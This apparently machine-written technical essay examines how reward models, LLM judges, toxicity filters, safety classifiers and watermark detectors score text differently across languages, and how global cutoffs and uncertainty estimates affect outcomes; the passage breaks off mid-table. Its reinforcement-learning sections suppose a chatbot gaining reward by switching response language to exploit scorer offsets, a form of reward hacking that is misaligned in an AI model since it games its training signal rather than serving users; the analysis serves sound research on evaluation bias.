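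Such comparisons would have to link all the languages. In the classical Bradley–Terry model, where every item has its own score, the scores are determined up to a single constant only if a chain of comparisons connects all items (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Ordinary preference data form a separate cluster for each prompt. Connecting 23 languages takes comparisons across at least 22 language pairs, such as English paired with each of the others.

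Another way to determine $c(x)$ is to change the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero. The penalty makes reward models easier to combine, but it is unhelpful for a cutoff because it pulls a pair of good responses and a pair of bad ones towards the same midpoint.

Absolute ratings avoid this problem. Suppose that a model learns to match the ratings of $n$ responses to one prompt, and let $e_j$ be the difference between the score and the rating of response $j$, with average $\bar e$. The mean squared error is

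$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^2$$

Adding a constant to all $n$ scores changes only the second term, so the loss now depends on the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use this split to test whether training on average ratings improves selection across prompts.

Ratings constrain the offset only in the languages they cover, and only if raters in each language are equally strict. URM-LLaMA, one of the four reward models in the 23-language test, was trained on ratings of individual responses. Its scores still varied with language about as much as the scores of the Qwen-based model, which was trained on pairs. The pairwise loss leaves the offset free, but that is probably not the whole explanation.

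### Judges and responses that switch language

The derivation does not apply to prompted LLM judges, because their developers did not fit the ratings with a loss that stays the same when a constant is added to the scores. The judges in the 23-language test still rated Hindi higher than English. Either their offsets have a different cause, or both kinds of scorer share a cause other than the pairwise loss.

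If the score offset $b$ depends on the language of the response, it does not cancel when two responses to the same prompt are in different languages. The gap between a Hindi and an English response then includes $b_{hi}-b_{en}$, and best-of-n selection favours the language with the higher offset. Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning could get more reward by switching languages. This would work only if the offset depends on the response language. Their data cannot show whether it does, because the prompt and response were always translated into the same language. Scoring Hindi responses to English prompts, and the reverse, would separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the response language.

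### The uncertainty explanation

An offset that training leaves undetermined could go in either direction, so the tendency towards higher scores in lower-resource languages needs a separate explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause is uncertainty. A scorer may have learned a demanding standard for good writing in a language with a lot of training text, but a vaguer one in a less familiar language, where the same response gets a higher score.

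To measure uncertainty, they used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each response, which is high if a language model finds the text surprising. The model reads the instruction $c$ and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or word fragment) of the response:

$$\text{NLL}=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log P(t_j\mid t_{<j},c)$$

If a sentence has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, their negative natural log probabilities sum to 2.08. If its translation into another language has six tokens with the same probabilities, the sum is 4.16, but the average per token is 0.69 in both cases.

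The team chose the sum because language models tend to split less familiar languages into more tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens would hide much of the extra surprise. For URM-LLaMA, the average sum was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the averages per token were 33.97 and 33.52. The choice is reasonable in principle because the sum gives the probability of the whole response, and since the content is the same in every language, a higher sum should mean the model finds the language harder.

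Averaged over the four reward models and all categories, languages with a higher NLL did get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Three other measures that do not use token probabilities pointed the same way:

| Scorer | Measure of uncertainty | Rank correlation with score across languages |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA | Disagreement among its five attribute scores | 0.73 |
| URM-LLaMA | Variance that the model predicts for its own scores | 0.43 |
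| Qwen 2.5 72B | Semantic entropy | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Semantic entropy | 0.65 |

To measure semantic entropy, the team sampled five written judgments of each response and grouped those with the same meaning. The entropy is 0 if all five are in one group and 1.61 if each is in a separate group.

These measures are useful checks, but each has a weakness. URM-LLaMA's score combines its five attribute scores. If a good response scores high on helpfulness and middling on verbosity, the overall score and the disagreement between attributes both rise, even though uncertainty hasn't changed. The correlation of 0.92 across individual responses makes this a serious possibility. Semantic entropy depends on a second model, which is used to determine whether two judgments mean the same thing. If that model is less reliable in Hindi, it may split equivalent judgments into separate groups and so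 raise the entropy.

There are also only 23 languages. A correlation of 0.65 across 23 independent points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.85, and languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Italian are hardly independent. Script, amount of training text and number of tokens tend to vary together, so 23 points are too few to separate their effects.

### Does uncertainty account for the language effect?

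Zhou and colleagues next tested whether language still predicts scores once NLL is taken into account. For each reward model and category, they fitted

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{NLL}+\gamma_\ell+\varepsilon$$

where $\gamma_\ell$ is a constant for each language. They compared this with a model that has only the NLL term and one that has only the language constants. Adding language to NLL improved the fit significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. The exception was URM-LLaMA on Safety.

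The paper concludes that uncertainty does not fully account for the language effect. Its published values suggest that controlling for NLL does not reduce the effect at all on average. Across the 16 combinations, language alone explains an average of 4.4 percent of the variance in scores, and it adds 4.6 percent to a model that already includes NLL. For Skywork-LLaMA on Chat-Hard, the language effect rises from 16.5 to 19.1 percent when NLL is included.

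But this regression cannot rule out uncertainty as an explanation either. Because each language has its own constant, $\beta_1$ measures only whether more surprising responses score higher than less surprising ones in the same language. If the model is more uncertain about Hindi as a whole and therefore scores Hindi responses higher, that effect becomes part of Hindi's constant.

The team also fitted a separate regression within each language. Each cell in the table below gives the rank correlation between average NLL and average score across the 23 languages. The brackets give the number of languages in which scores rise significantly with NLL, then the number in which they fall significantly.

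| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | 0.58 (3, 0) | 0.86 (23, 0) | −0.14 (23, 0) | 0.81 (2, 1) |
| Skywork-Gemma | 0.17 (1, 0) | 0.63 (0, 3) | −0.66 (23, 0) | 0.65 (2, 0) |
| Skywork-LLaMA | 0.58 (0, 7) | 0.55 (0, 16) | 0.46 (19, 0) | 0.36 (16, 0) |
| URM-LLaMA | 0.12 (0, 16) | 0.50 (0, 23) | 0.23 (8, 0) | 0.39 (23, 0) |

The correlations average 0.38, less than half the headline figure of 0.81. Nine are significantly positive, one is significantly negative, and six are not significant. Skywork-LLaMA on Safety, the source of the large gap between English and Ukrainian, is among those six.

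The slopes within languages are even less consistent. URM-LLaMA gives lower scores to responses with a higher NLL in all 23 languages on Chat-Hard, and higher scores in all 23 on Safety. Yet on Chat-Hard, languages with a higher NLL get higher scores overall. Skywork-Gemma shows the opposite pattern on Reasoning, where scores rise with NLL within languages but fall with it between languages. A simple rule that surprising text gets a higher score cannot produce these results.

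### What the summed likelihood measures

The NLL figures are also doubtful. Dividing the summed NLLs by the per-token averages gives roughly 278 tokens for a Hebrew response and 108 for an English one, a ratio of 2.6, which is the same as the ratio between the sums. Nearly all of the difference in "uncertainty" between Hebrew and English therefore comes from the number of tokens.

A per-token average of about 33 is also far too high. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average 11.8, and a working language model should average much less. Skywork-Gemma's sums range from 559 to 954 on the same texts, compared with 3,616 to 9,491 for Skywork-LLaMA.

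One possible cause is that developers replace the layer that predicts the next token when they build a reward model. If the team calculated the NLL from the reward models' own weights, the Llama and Qwen models would have lacked a trained layer for this. The Gemma models would still have had one because they reuse their input layer to predict tokens. According to the paper, the NLL came from the base model behind each reward model, but the two Llama-based reward models have slightly different sums, which would be odd if they shared a base. This is a guess, and rerunning the calculation with the public base models would settle it. If this is right, the NLL of three of the four reward models is little more than a token count.

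In that case, the slopes within languages mostly show how each reward model responds to length, and it wouldn't be surprising that their signs differ. Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems by comparing an incorrect answer with short (171 words on average) and long (477 words) versions of a correct one. An older reward model was more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was long, while several newer ones were less likely to. But length doesn't explain the language offsets either. If it did, URM-LLaMA and Skywork-LLaMA would be giving lower scores to longer responses within a language on Chat-Hard, but higher scores to languages that need more tokens.

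### Evidence in the other direction

Studies of LLM judges have mostly found that unfamiliar text gets lower scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that LLMs judging summaries prefer text with low perplexity, a measure based on the average surprise per token. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 overrated likely sentences and underrated unlikely ones, compared with human scores. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) reports that three models checking mathematical solutions were more likely to mark a solution as wrong when its perplexity was higher.

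These studies varied the text rather than the language, so they don't contradict the finding that Hindi gets higher scores than English. But they make it harder to explain that finding by surprise alone, because if the effect within a language carried over to differences between languages, Hindi would score lower than English.

Pretraining may still play a part. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found low consistency between languages in all the reward models it tested, and proposes that the mix of languages in pretraining is responsible. In the 23-language test, the reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, gave Chinese its lowest average in three of the four categories. This fits the idea that reward models score familiar languages more strictly. But Skywork-LLaMA, whose base model comes from an American company, gave Chinese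 its second-lowest average in all four categories, above only English.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, several measures of uncertainty are associated with higher scores across languages, and language still has an effect after controlling for the NLL of individual responses. The data do not show that uncertainty causes the higher scores. One could test this by training the same base model on more Hindi text before turning it into a reward model, then checking whether its Hindi scores fall.

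Uncertainty could also explain the narrower spread conjectured earlier, with scores in less familiar languages pulled towards the middle. Suppose the score reflects only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between a response's quality $q$ and the average quality $\mu$, so that the score is $\mu+\lambda(q-\mu)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Hindi, a response one point below average scores $\mu-0.9$ in English and $\mu-0.6$ in Hindi. A response one point above average scores 0.3 lower in Hindi than in English.

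Pairwise accuracy offers some support for this account. Adding a constant to every score in a language would not change accuracy, but on Chat, Skywork-LLaMA's accuracy was 99 percent in English, 83 percent in Hindi and 74 percent in Hebrew. At least for this model, then, the difference between languages is more than a constant. Random errors could also lower accuracy, but they would not by themselves raise the average score, and the model's average score for rejected responses was much higher in Hindi and Hebrew than in English.

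## What one global threshold does in practice

The harm from a scale difference depends on what happens to texts above and below the cutoff. A toxicity filter that scores German too high removes harmless posts by German speakers, and one that scores Hindi too low lets Hindi speakers see more abuse. The measured effects of a single cutoff range from a tenfold difference between languages to almost none.

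### Moderation: German tweets and their translations

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Websites remove or review comments that score above a cutoff they choose. Because a high score counts against a comment, an upward offset in a language's scores makes the filter stricter for that language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

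In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. At the recommended cutoff of 0.7, a platform would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across all cutoffs, the median was 5.3 times as many.

Translation could explain part of this gap if it drops swearwords or slang. To check, the team translated Italian tweets into English, and the typical score barely changed. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English and report similar results, with German again scoring higher. The second check is stronger because any loss of swearwords or slang would affect both translations.

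Still, a median mostly reflects harmless tweets, while removals at 0.7 depend on the few very toxic ones. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites evidence that translating Brazilian Portuguese comments into English lowers toxicity scores most for highly toxic comments. If the same happened to German insults, the true gap at 0.7 is smaller than tenfold. Counting the Italian tweets above 0.7 before and after translation would help settle this, and the scores needed already exist.

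Nogara and colleagues also concluded that the bias grows with toxicity, because the gap between a tweet's German and English scores had a correlation of 0.9 with its German score. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the German score is part of the gap, so even two unrelated sets of scores with equal spread would give a correlation of 0.71.

More than a tenth of the German scores also share a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places. Neither umlauts nor particular words explain the repeats. Some step in the model may convert a whole range of raw outputs to one score, but outsiders cannot inspect it. A constant offset would not produce these repeats, so subtracting a constant would not fully repair the German scores.

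German posters seem to have more tweets wrongly removed, but the tweets had no human toxicity labels, so some of the extra removals in the tenfold gap may have been justified. The scores of Wikipedia summaries make it more likely that the scale is too strict for German. German summaries scored significantly higher than English ones, even though encyclopedia text contains few insults in any language.

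The bias can also mislead researchers. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of reader comments in German newspapers, gives the recommended cutoff for research as 0.7 to 0.9, adjusted to the application. A researcher who applies one such cutoff to several countries could wrongly conclude that German discussions are more toxic. Nogara and colleagues point to an earlier study of conspiracy messages on Telegram that rated German messages as more toxic than English ones. An offset in the scores could produce that difference on its own.

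### What has changed since, and the opposite error

The German scores date from 2022 and 2023. Jigsaw has retrained the model without publishing version numbers, so the gap may have changed. Hartmann and colleagues cite one comparison in which a later version moved about 10,000 benchmark prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. They still list the German bias among the service's faults and mention no fix. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Websites that move to another filter will need new cutoffs, because a Perspective score of 0.7 has no fixed equivalent on another scale.

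Perspective also makes the opposite error, scoring abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, but one word is weak evidence. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) claims more broadly that Perspective scores toxicity too low in lower-resource languages, but it offers this to explain why a result failed to replicate and doesn't measure it. If both errors are real, no global cutoff fixes them. Raising the cutoff to protect German posters lets through more Hindi abuse, and lowering it removes more harmless German posts.

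A cutoff of 0.7 would have different consequences in different languages even without these errors. Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that were half toxic and half non-toxic. If this worked perfectly, a score of 0.7 would mean a 70 percent chance of toxicity in such data. The same score would mean an 11 percent chance on a website where 5 percent of comments are toxic, and a 37 percent chance where 20 percent are.

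### Error rates in newer safety classifiers

Many newer safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned on labelled prompts. Unlike reward models trained on pairs, they can learn an offset between languages from the share of training prompts labelled harmful in each. Suppose half of the English training prompts are harmful, but 80 percent of the Hindi ones are. The odds of harm are then four times as high in Hindi, and a well-fitted classifier learns this. Content that gets a harm probability of 0.5 in English gets 0.8 in Hindi, so a single threshold blocks a larger share of harmless requests in Hindi than in English.

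*HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), Astroware's report on an earlier version of its filter, describes a sensible remedy, which is to train on data that cover 46 languages and balance harmful and harmless prompts so that a prompt's language does not predict its label. The smaller of the two models wrongly flags 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and misses 9.5 percent of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks.

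Such averages cannot show whether the balancing worked in every language. If 90 percent of the harmless test prompts were in English, with a false-positive rate of 3 percent, a rate of 16 percent in the other languages would also give 4.3 percent overall. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want developers to report performance separately for every supported language.

Many comparisons of filters also use F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number. Suppose a filter sees 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of two languages. In one language it misses 20 harmful prompts and blocks no harmless ones. In the other it blocks all the harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones. F1 is 0.89 in both languages, so it doesn't show which users face missed harm and which face needless refusals.

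In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived safety rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and generated about 51,000 prompts and responses in 13 language settings without translation. The benchmark is useful for estimating how often a filter would err under local rules. But its items are not parallel across languages, so a higher error rate in Korean could come from the filter's scale, harder prompts or different rules. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6 percent of the time, so small differences between languages could also come from the labels.

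### Translation

Developers of translation systems use metric scores to decide whether a new system should replace an old one. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) evaluated metrics against 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems, comparing the difference in metric score with the difference in average human rating for each pair of systems. The ranges of three neural metrics, COMET, Prism and especially BLEURT, varied between language pairs.

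When the spread of scores differs between language pairs, a rule such as "replace the system if COMET rises by 0.02" is stricter for the pairs with a narrow spread, and speakers of those languages wait longer for improvements. A constant offset between language pairs would not have this effect, because it cancels when one system's score is subtracted from another's for the same pair.

Kocmi and colleagues responded by judging the metrics only on how often they picked the better of two systems. COMET, one of the metrics with inconsistent ranges, did best, with 83 percent accuracy overall and 96.5 percent where human ratings of the two systems differed significantly.

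Cutoffs are even harder to set for single sentences. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022) machine-translated questions and requests into English and passed them to English-language software. They counted a translation as bad if the software handled the original English version correctly but failed on the translation. In their opening example, a Chinese question about Jamaican food in Cambridge becomes one about a meal in Jamaica.

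For each setup, Moghe and colleagues divided a metric's scores into ten bins and chose the cutoff that worked best on development data. Even with these fitted cutoffs, no single metric averaged more than 0.26 on any of the three tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Choosing a cutoff for each language cannot make a metric reliable if it barely separates good translations from bad ones. They also found the neural scores hard to interpret, largely because the scores have no defined range, and recommended that future metrics output labels instead.

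These studies predate current metrics, but developers still use a single cutoff for several languages, as the PISA-Bench team did in 2025.

### Watermark detection

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text from a language model. The generator slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key returns a higher score when the pattern is present. A false positive can get someone accused of passing off machine-written text as their own, so cutoffs are strict.

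Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) compared a global cutoff with per-language ones in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. They tested six watermarking schemes with three families of language models in 11 languages. Base models continued parallel sentences, and instruction-tuned models answered prompts by native speakers. Each combination had 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts per language. The team set the global cutoff so that 1 percent of unwatermarked texts from all languages pooled exceeded it, and each per-language cutoff so that 1 percent of that language's unwatermarked texts did.

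Pooling languages can hide a large disparity in false-positive rates. A 1 percent rate across 5,500 unwatermarked texts means 55 false positives. If all 55 were among the 500 texts in one language, that language would have a false-positive rate of 11 percent and the other ten would have none. Its high scores would also raise the shared cutoff, so more watermarked text in the other languages would go undetected.

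The table gives the share of watermarked texts detected, averaged over the 11 languages, for six of the 36 combinations.

| Scheme and model | Chance that a watermarked text outscores an unwatermarked one | Detected with global cutoff | Detected with per-language cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, Mistral (base) | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Unigram, Mistral (base) | 99.6% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| Unigram, Gemma (base) | 98.6% | 0.0% | 79.9% |
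| XSIR, Qwen (base) | 97.8% | 21.5% | 79.4% |
| KGW, Gemma (instruction-tuned) | 90.0% | 38.9% | 41.1% |
| XSIR, Qwen (instruction-tuned) | 85.4% | 4.3% | 28.6% |

Per-language cutoffs raised average detection by more than 10 points in only six combinations, all using Unigram or XSIR. For the other four schemes, they changed it by at most 3.4 points. The loss in detection from using a global cutoff therefore depends heavily on the scorer.

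The two largest failures have different causes. With Unigram and Gemma, some of the unwatermarked texts were in the wrong language, which pushed the global cutoff up to 14.14. After Nemecek and colleagues removed texts in the wrong language, the cutoff fell to 4.53 and detection rose to 98.7 percent, still with a single cutoff for all languages. With XSIR and Qwen, the same cleaning did not help. The global cutoff for this pair caught 82 percent of watermarked text in Hindi and 17 percent in English.

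In Nemecek and colleagues' comparison, separate cutoffs for each language added only about 2 points to the detection rate for KGW with Gemma. This suggests that calibration by language is not the main reason for the low detection rates of instruction-tuned models. The paper attributes those rates mostly to calibration, because watermarked texts still tended to outscore unwatermarked ones. But the scores overlap too much for a cutoff that allows only 1 percent false positives. If both groups of scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a 90 percent chance that a watermarked text outscores an unwatermarked one would correspond to about 30 percent detection at that cutoff.

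### Training-data selection

Filtering training data with a global cutoff changes each language's share of the text. Suppose a corpus has a million documents in each of languages A and B from the earlier example, and the documents are equally good but score 0.8 higher in B. A cutoff of 0 keeps 500,000 documents in A and 692,000 in B, so B's share rises from 50 to 58 percent. A cutoff of 2 keeps about 80,000 in A and 217,000 in B, which raises B's share to 73 percent.

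A stricter filter thus distorts the language mix more. Speakers of A get a model trained on less text in their language, while speakers of B get one trained on more text of slightly lower quality. At the stricter cutoff, 3.2 percent of the documents kept in B are bad, compared with 0.8 percent in A.

Errors of this kind are hard to notice later. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and researchers also use it to grade finished models. A model never learns from text the filter wrongly removed, and a test with the same tool cannot reveal the loss. The evidence Hartmann and colleagues cite concerns African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. A filter could also wrongly remove harmless German text from a multilingual corpus, but they report no measurement of this.

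Removing a fixed percentage of documents within each language, as the Apertus team did for toxicity, preserves the language mix whatever the offset. But it assumes that every language has the same share of text worth keeping. Suppose two languages have identical scales, but only 10 percent of the documents in one are good. Keeping the top-scoring half of that language's documents leaves a set that is 19 percent good. A global cutoff of 0 keeps only 23 percent of that language's documents, but 37 percent of those are good.

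### Reinforcement learning

Some reinforcement learning methods, including the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several responses to a prompt and subtract the average score from each response's score. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. A constant score offset for a language cancels out when all the responses are in that language, but it can affect training when the responses are in different languages.

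The example below has four responses to one prompt, listed from best to worst. Language B again adds 0.8 to every score.

| Response | Score, all in A | Minus average | Score, all in B | Minus average | Score, last two in B | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
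| 4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

If all four responses are in the same language, the offset raises each score and the average equally, so it cancels. If the method also divides by the standard deviation of the four scores, a difference in spread cancels too. But when only the last two responses are in language B, training encourages response 3 and discourages response 2, even though response 2 is better.

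Let $b$ be the offset and $m$ the share of responses in B. Subtracting the average leaves a bonus of $(1-m)b$ for each response in B and a penalty of $mb$ for each one in A. The gap between B and A is always $b$, so the incentive to switch to B doesn't weaken as more responses switch. Once every response is in B, the offset cancels again, and the scores don't reward switching back to A.

A cutoff inside the reward can make the offset matter again, even without switching. In Llama 2, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. Suppose two responses have safety scores of 0.10 and 0.20 in one language and 0.20 and 0.30 in another. The safety score becomes the reward for one response in the first language and for neither in the second. Subtracting the average afterwards cannot undo this.

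A trained model may not follow this incentive. Even if the offset depends on the response language, training can reward switching only if the model sometimes responds in the other language. The wrong-language text in the watermark audit shows that models can drift into another language without any reward for it. Zhou and colleagues did not train a chatbot to test whether the offsets cause switching. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the raw scores and once with the offset removed, and compare how often each version switches.

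### The case for a global cutoff

A global cutoff is simple to run and needs no language labels, which can be wrong for short comments or text that mixes languages. With per-language cutoffs, a wrong label means the wrong cutoff is applied. If scores are comparable across languages, a global cutoff is also correct. It accepts the same share of good responses in every language, and the same share of bad ones, so overall acceptance rates differ only when the quality of the responses differs.

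Small offsets don't necessarily justify separate cutoffs, because a cutoff based on less data is less precise. With bell-shaped scores, a cutoff for a 1 percent false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.17 standard deviations with 500 texts and 0.05 with 5,500. At the sample sizes in the watermark audit, a global cutoff is more accurate on average for a language whose offset is below roughly 0.16 standard deviations. Many real offsets are much larger. For one reward model, the gap Zhou and colleagues found between English and Ukrainian corresponds to an offset of about 1.2 standard deviations.

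## How uncertainty in a score affects acceptance

A cutoff can affect two languages differently even when there is no offset between their scores. If scores contain more random error in one language, more bad responses in that language reach the cutoff by luck, and more good ones miss it. Some scorers estimate the likely size of this error, and developers can use the estimate to reject doubtful responses or send them to human reviewers. Speakers of less familiar languages can lose many good responses under these rules, which also do not correct an offset.

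### Where the uncertainty comes from

Human raters disagree about many responses, so some have no single correct rating. Scorers are also unreliable on text that differs from their training data, such as Ukrainian medical advice for a model trained mostly on English chat. An LLM judge that picks its words partly at random can rate the same response 3 in one run and 4 in the next.

Each source of uncertainty has a different remedy. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation between runs. More training data mainly reduces uncertainty about unfamiliar text, and it does not make raters agree.

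Researchers call disagreement among raters aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty due to limited training data epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models from ETH Zurich, gives a standard formula for separating them. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers the first of two responses and 0 otherwise, $X$ the pair of responses, and $\theta$ the weights of a reward model. Then

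$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X]=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X,\theta]\big)$$

The first term, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much predictions differ between models that all fit the training data. The second term, aleatoric uncertainty, measures how evenly those models predict that annotators will split.

Suppose ten models all predict that 50 percent of annotators will prefer the first response. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is then 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If five models predict 90 percent and the other five predict 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. More training labels would help in the second case but not in the first.

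### How to estimate it

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in an LLM judge's score is to run the judge several times and take the mean and standard deviation of the ratings. If the runs are independent with a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $m$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$, so four runs halve the random error. Zhou and colleagues instead set their judges' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. This removes most of the variation between runs but does not correct other errors. A judge that misreads a Hindi idiom can give the same wrong rating every time, so a small spread is not evidence that the rating is right.

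A reward model can also learn to predict its own error. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, describe the design behind URM-LLaMA, one of the models in the 23-language test. Its last part, or head, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of five attributes of a response. A common loss for such a head, given a human rating $y$, is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

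If the prediction is off by 1, the loss is 0.50 for $\sigma=1$, 1.31 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.82 for $\sigma=2$. Training therefore pushes $\sigma$ towards the typical size of the error on similar text. Most of that error can come from disagreement among raters, so $\sigma$ is mainly an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For a language without any training ratings, $\sigma$ is an extrapolation.

The sample code on the model's Hugging Face page prints a score for each response (2.33 and 12.44 in its example) but no estimate of uncertainty.

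Ensembles are the most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A developer trains $K$ reward models that differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes also in their training data. The score is the mean $\bar r$ of the models' scores $r_k$, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}$$

Lou and colleagues also built an ensemble of three. If the scores follow a bell curve, $u$ is typically off by about half its value with three members and about 16 percent with 20. Training 20 large models takes a lot of compute, so the members of many ensembles share one language model and differ only in small added parts. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it runs a single model several times, randomly switching off parts of it in each pass.

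If the members of an ensemble learned only from pairs, each member's scores can have their own offset, and the differences between these offsets would look like uncertainty about quality. To limit this, *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the midpoint of the two scores in each pair.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It keeps the language model fixed and treats the final weights, which turn an embedding $z$ into a score, as uncertain. Before training, the weights have a bell curve with variance $1/\lambda$, and each comparison narrows it. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty is

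$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. Only differences within pairs enter $H$, which matters for language offsets. Imagine embeddings with just two numbers, one for the quality of the content and one that is 1 for Hindi and 0 for English. If both responses in every pair are in the same language, the second number always cancels. Suppose the squared differences in the first number add up to 99, and $\lambda=1$. An English response with the embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a Hindi response with (1, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

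The larger value for Hindi is correct in a sense, because the training data do not determine the Hindi offset. But the value depends mainly on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses. As $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the range that *RewardUQ* tried, the value for Hindi would fall from about 32 to 3.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a middle option between modeling uncertainty in only the last layer and training a full ensemble. The method finds a few directions in which the network's weights can vary, keeps a normal distribution over the weights along those directions, and updates it after each comparison. The developer can draw as many reward models from this distribution as needed. The method was faster than four common alternatives, including ensembles and dropout, and at least as well calibrated. The experiments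 used simulated control tasks, so it may work less well on language models.

### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a shared language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the model), Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and a Bayesian last layer. It starts from either general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It uses UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, to choose the settings, and repeats the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test uses RewardBench, an English benchmark.

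Each method gives a response an interval, which is its score plus or minus a multiple of $u$. A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. The paper ranks methods by

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the confident ones among them. Suppose that a method gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 60 of them confidently, and is confident in 5 of its 20 errors. Its ranking score is $60/84-5/36$, or about 0.58.

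The Bayesian layer led in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better with a Skywork model than with a general one, because they depend on the quality of the model's embeddings. The gains diminished with size, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Results from Lou and colleagues also suggest that the starting model matters. Their model scored 92.9 on RewardBench when they started from a Skywork reward model and 89.9 when they started from another, although the two also use different versions of Llama.

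Calibration was reasonable, with predicted preference probabilities usually within 10 percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. Those frequencies usually fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 4 points on average, but the error was much larger for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The measure for bounds penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so the error would be zero if every interval ran from 0 to 1. The ranking score guards against this, because such intervals never produce a confident prediction.

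These results are useful for comparing two responses, but they show little about decisions at a cutoff, because adding 5 points to every Hindi score and its interval would change none of the measures. A developer could repeat the test on M-RewardBench to check whether pairwise calibration holds in other languages, but testing decisions at a cutoff requires labels for single responses.

### What noise does at a cutoff

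In language A from the earlier example, half of the responses are good. Good responses average +1, bad ones average −1, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Language D is identical, except that every score also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which raises the standard deviation in each group to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

| | A, cutoff 0 | D, cutoff 0 | A, cutoff 2 | D, cutoff 2 |
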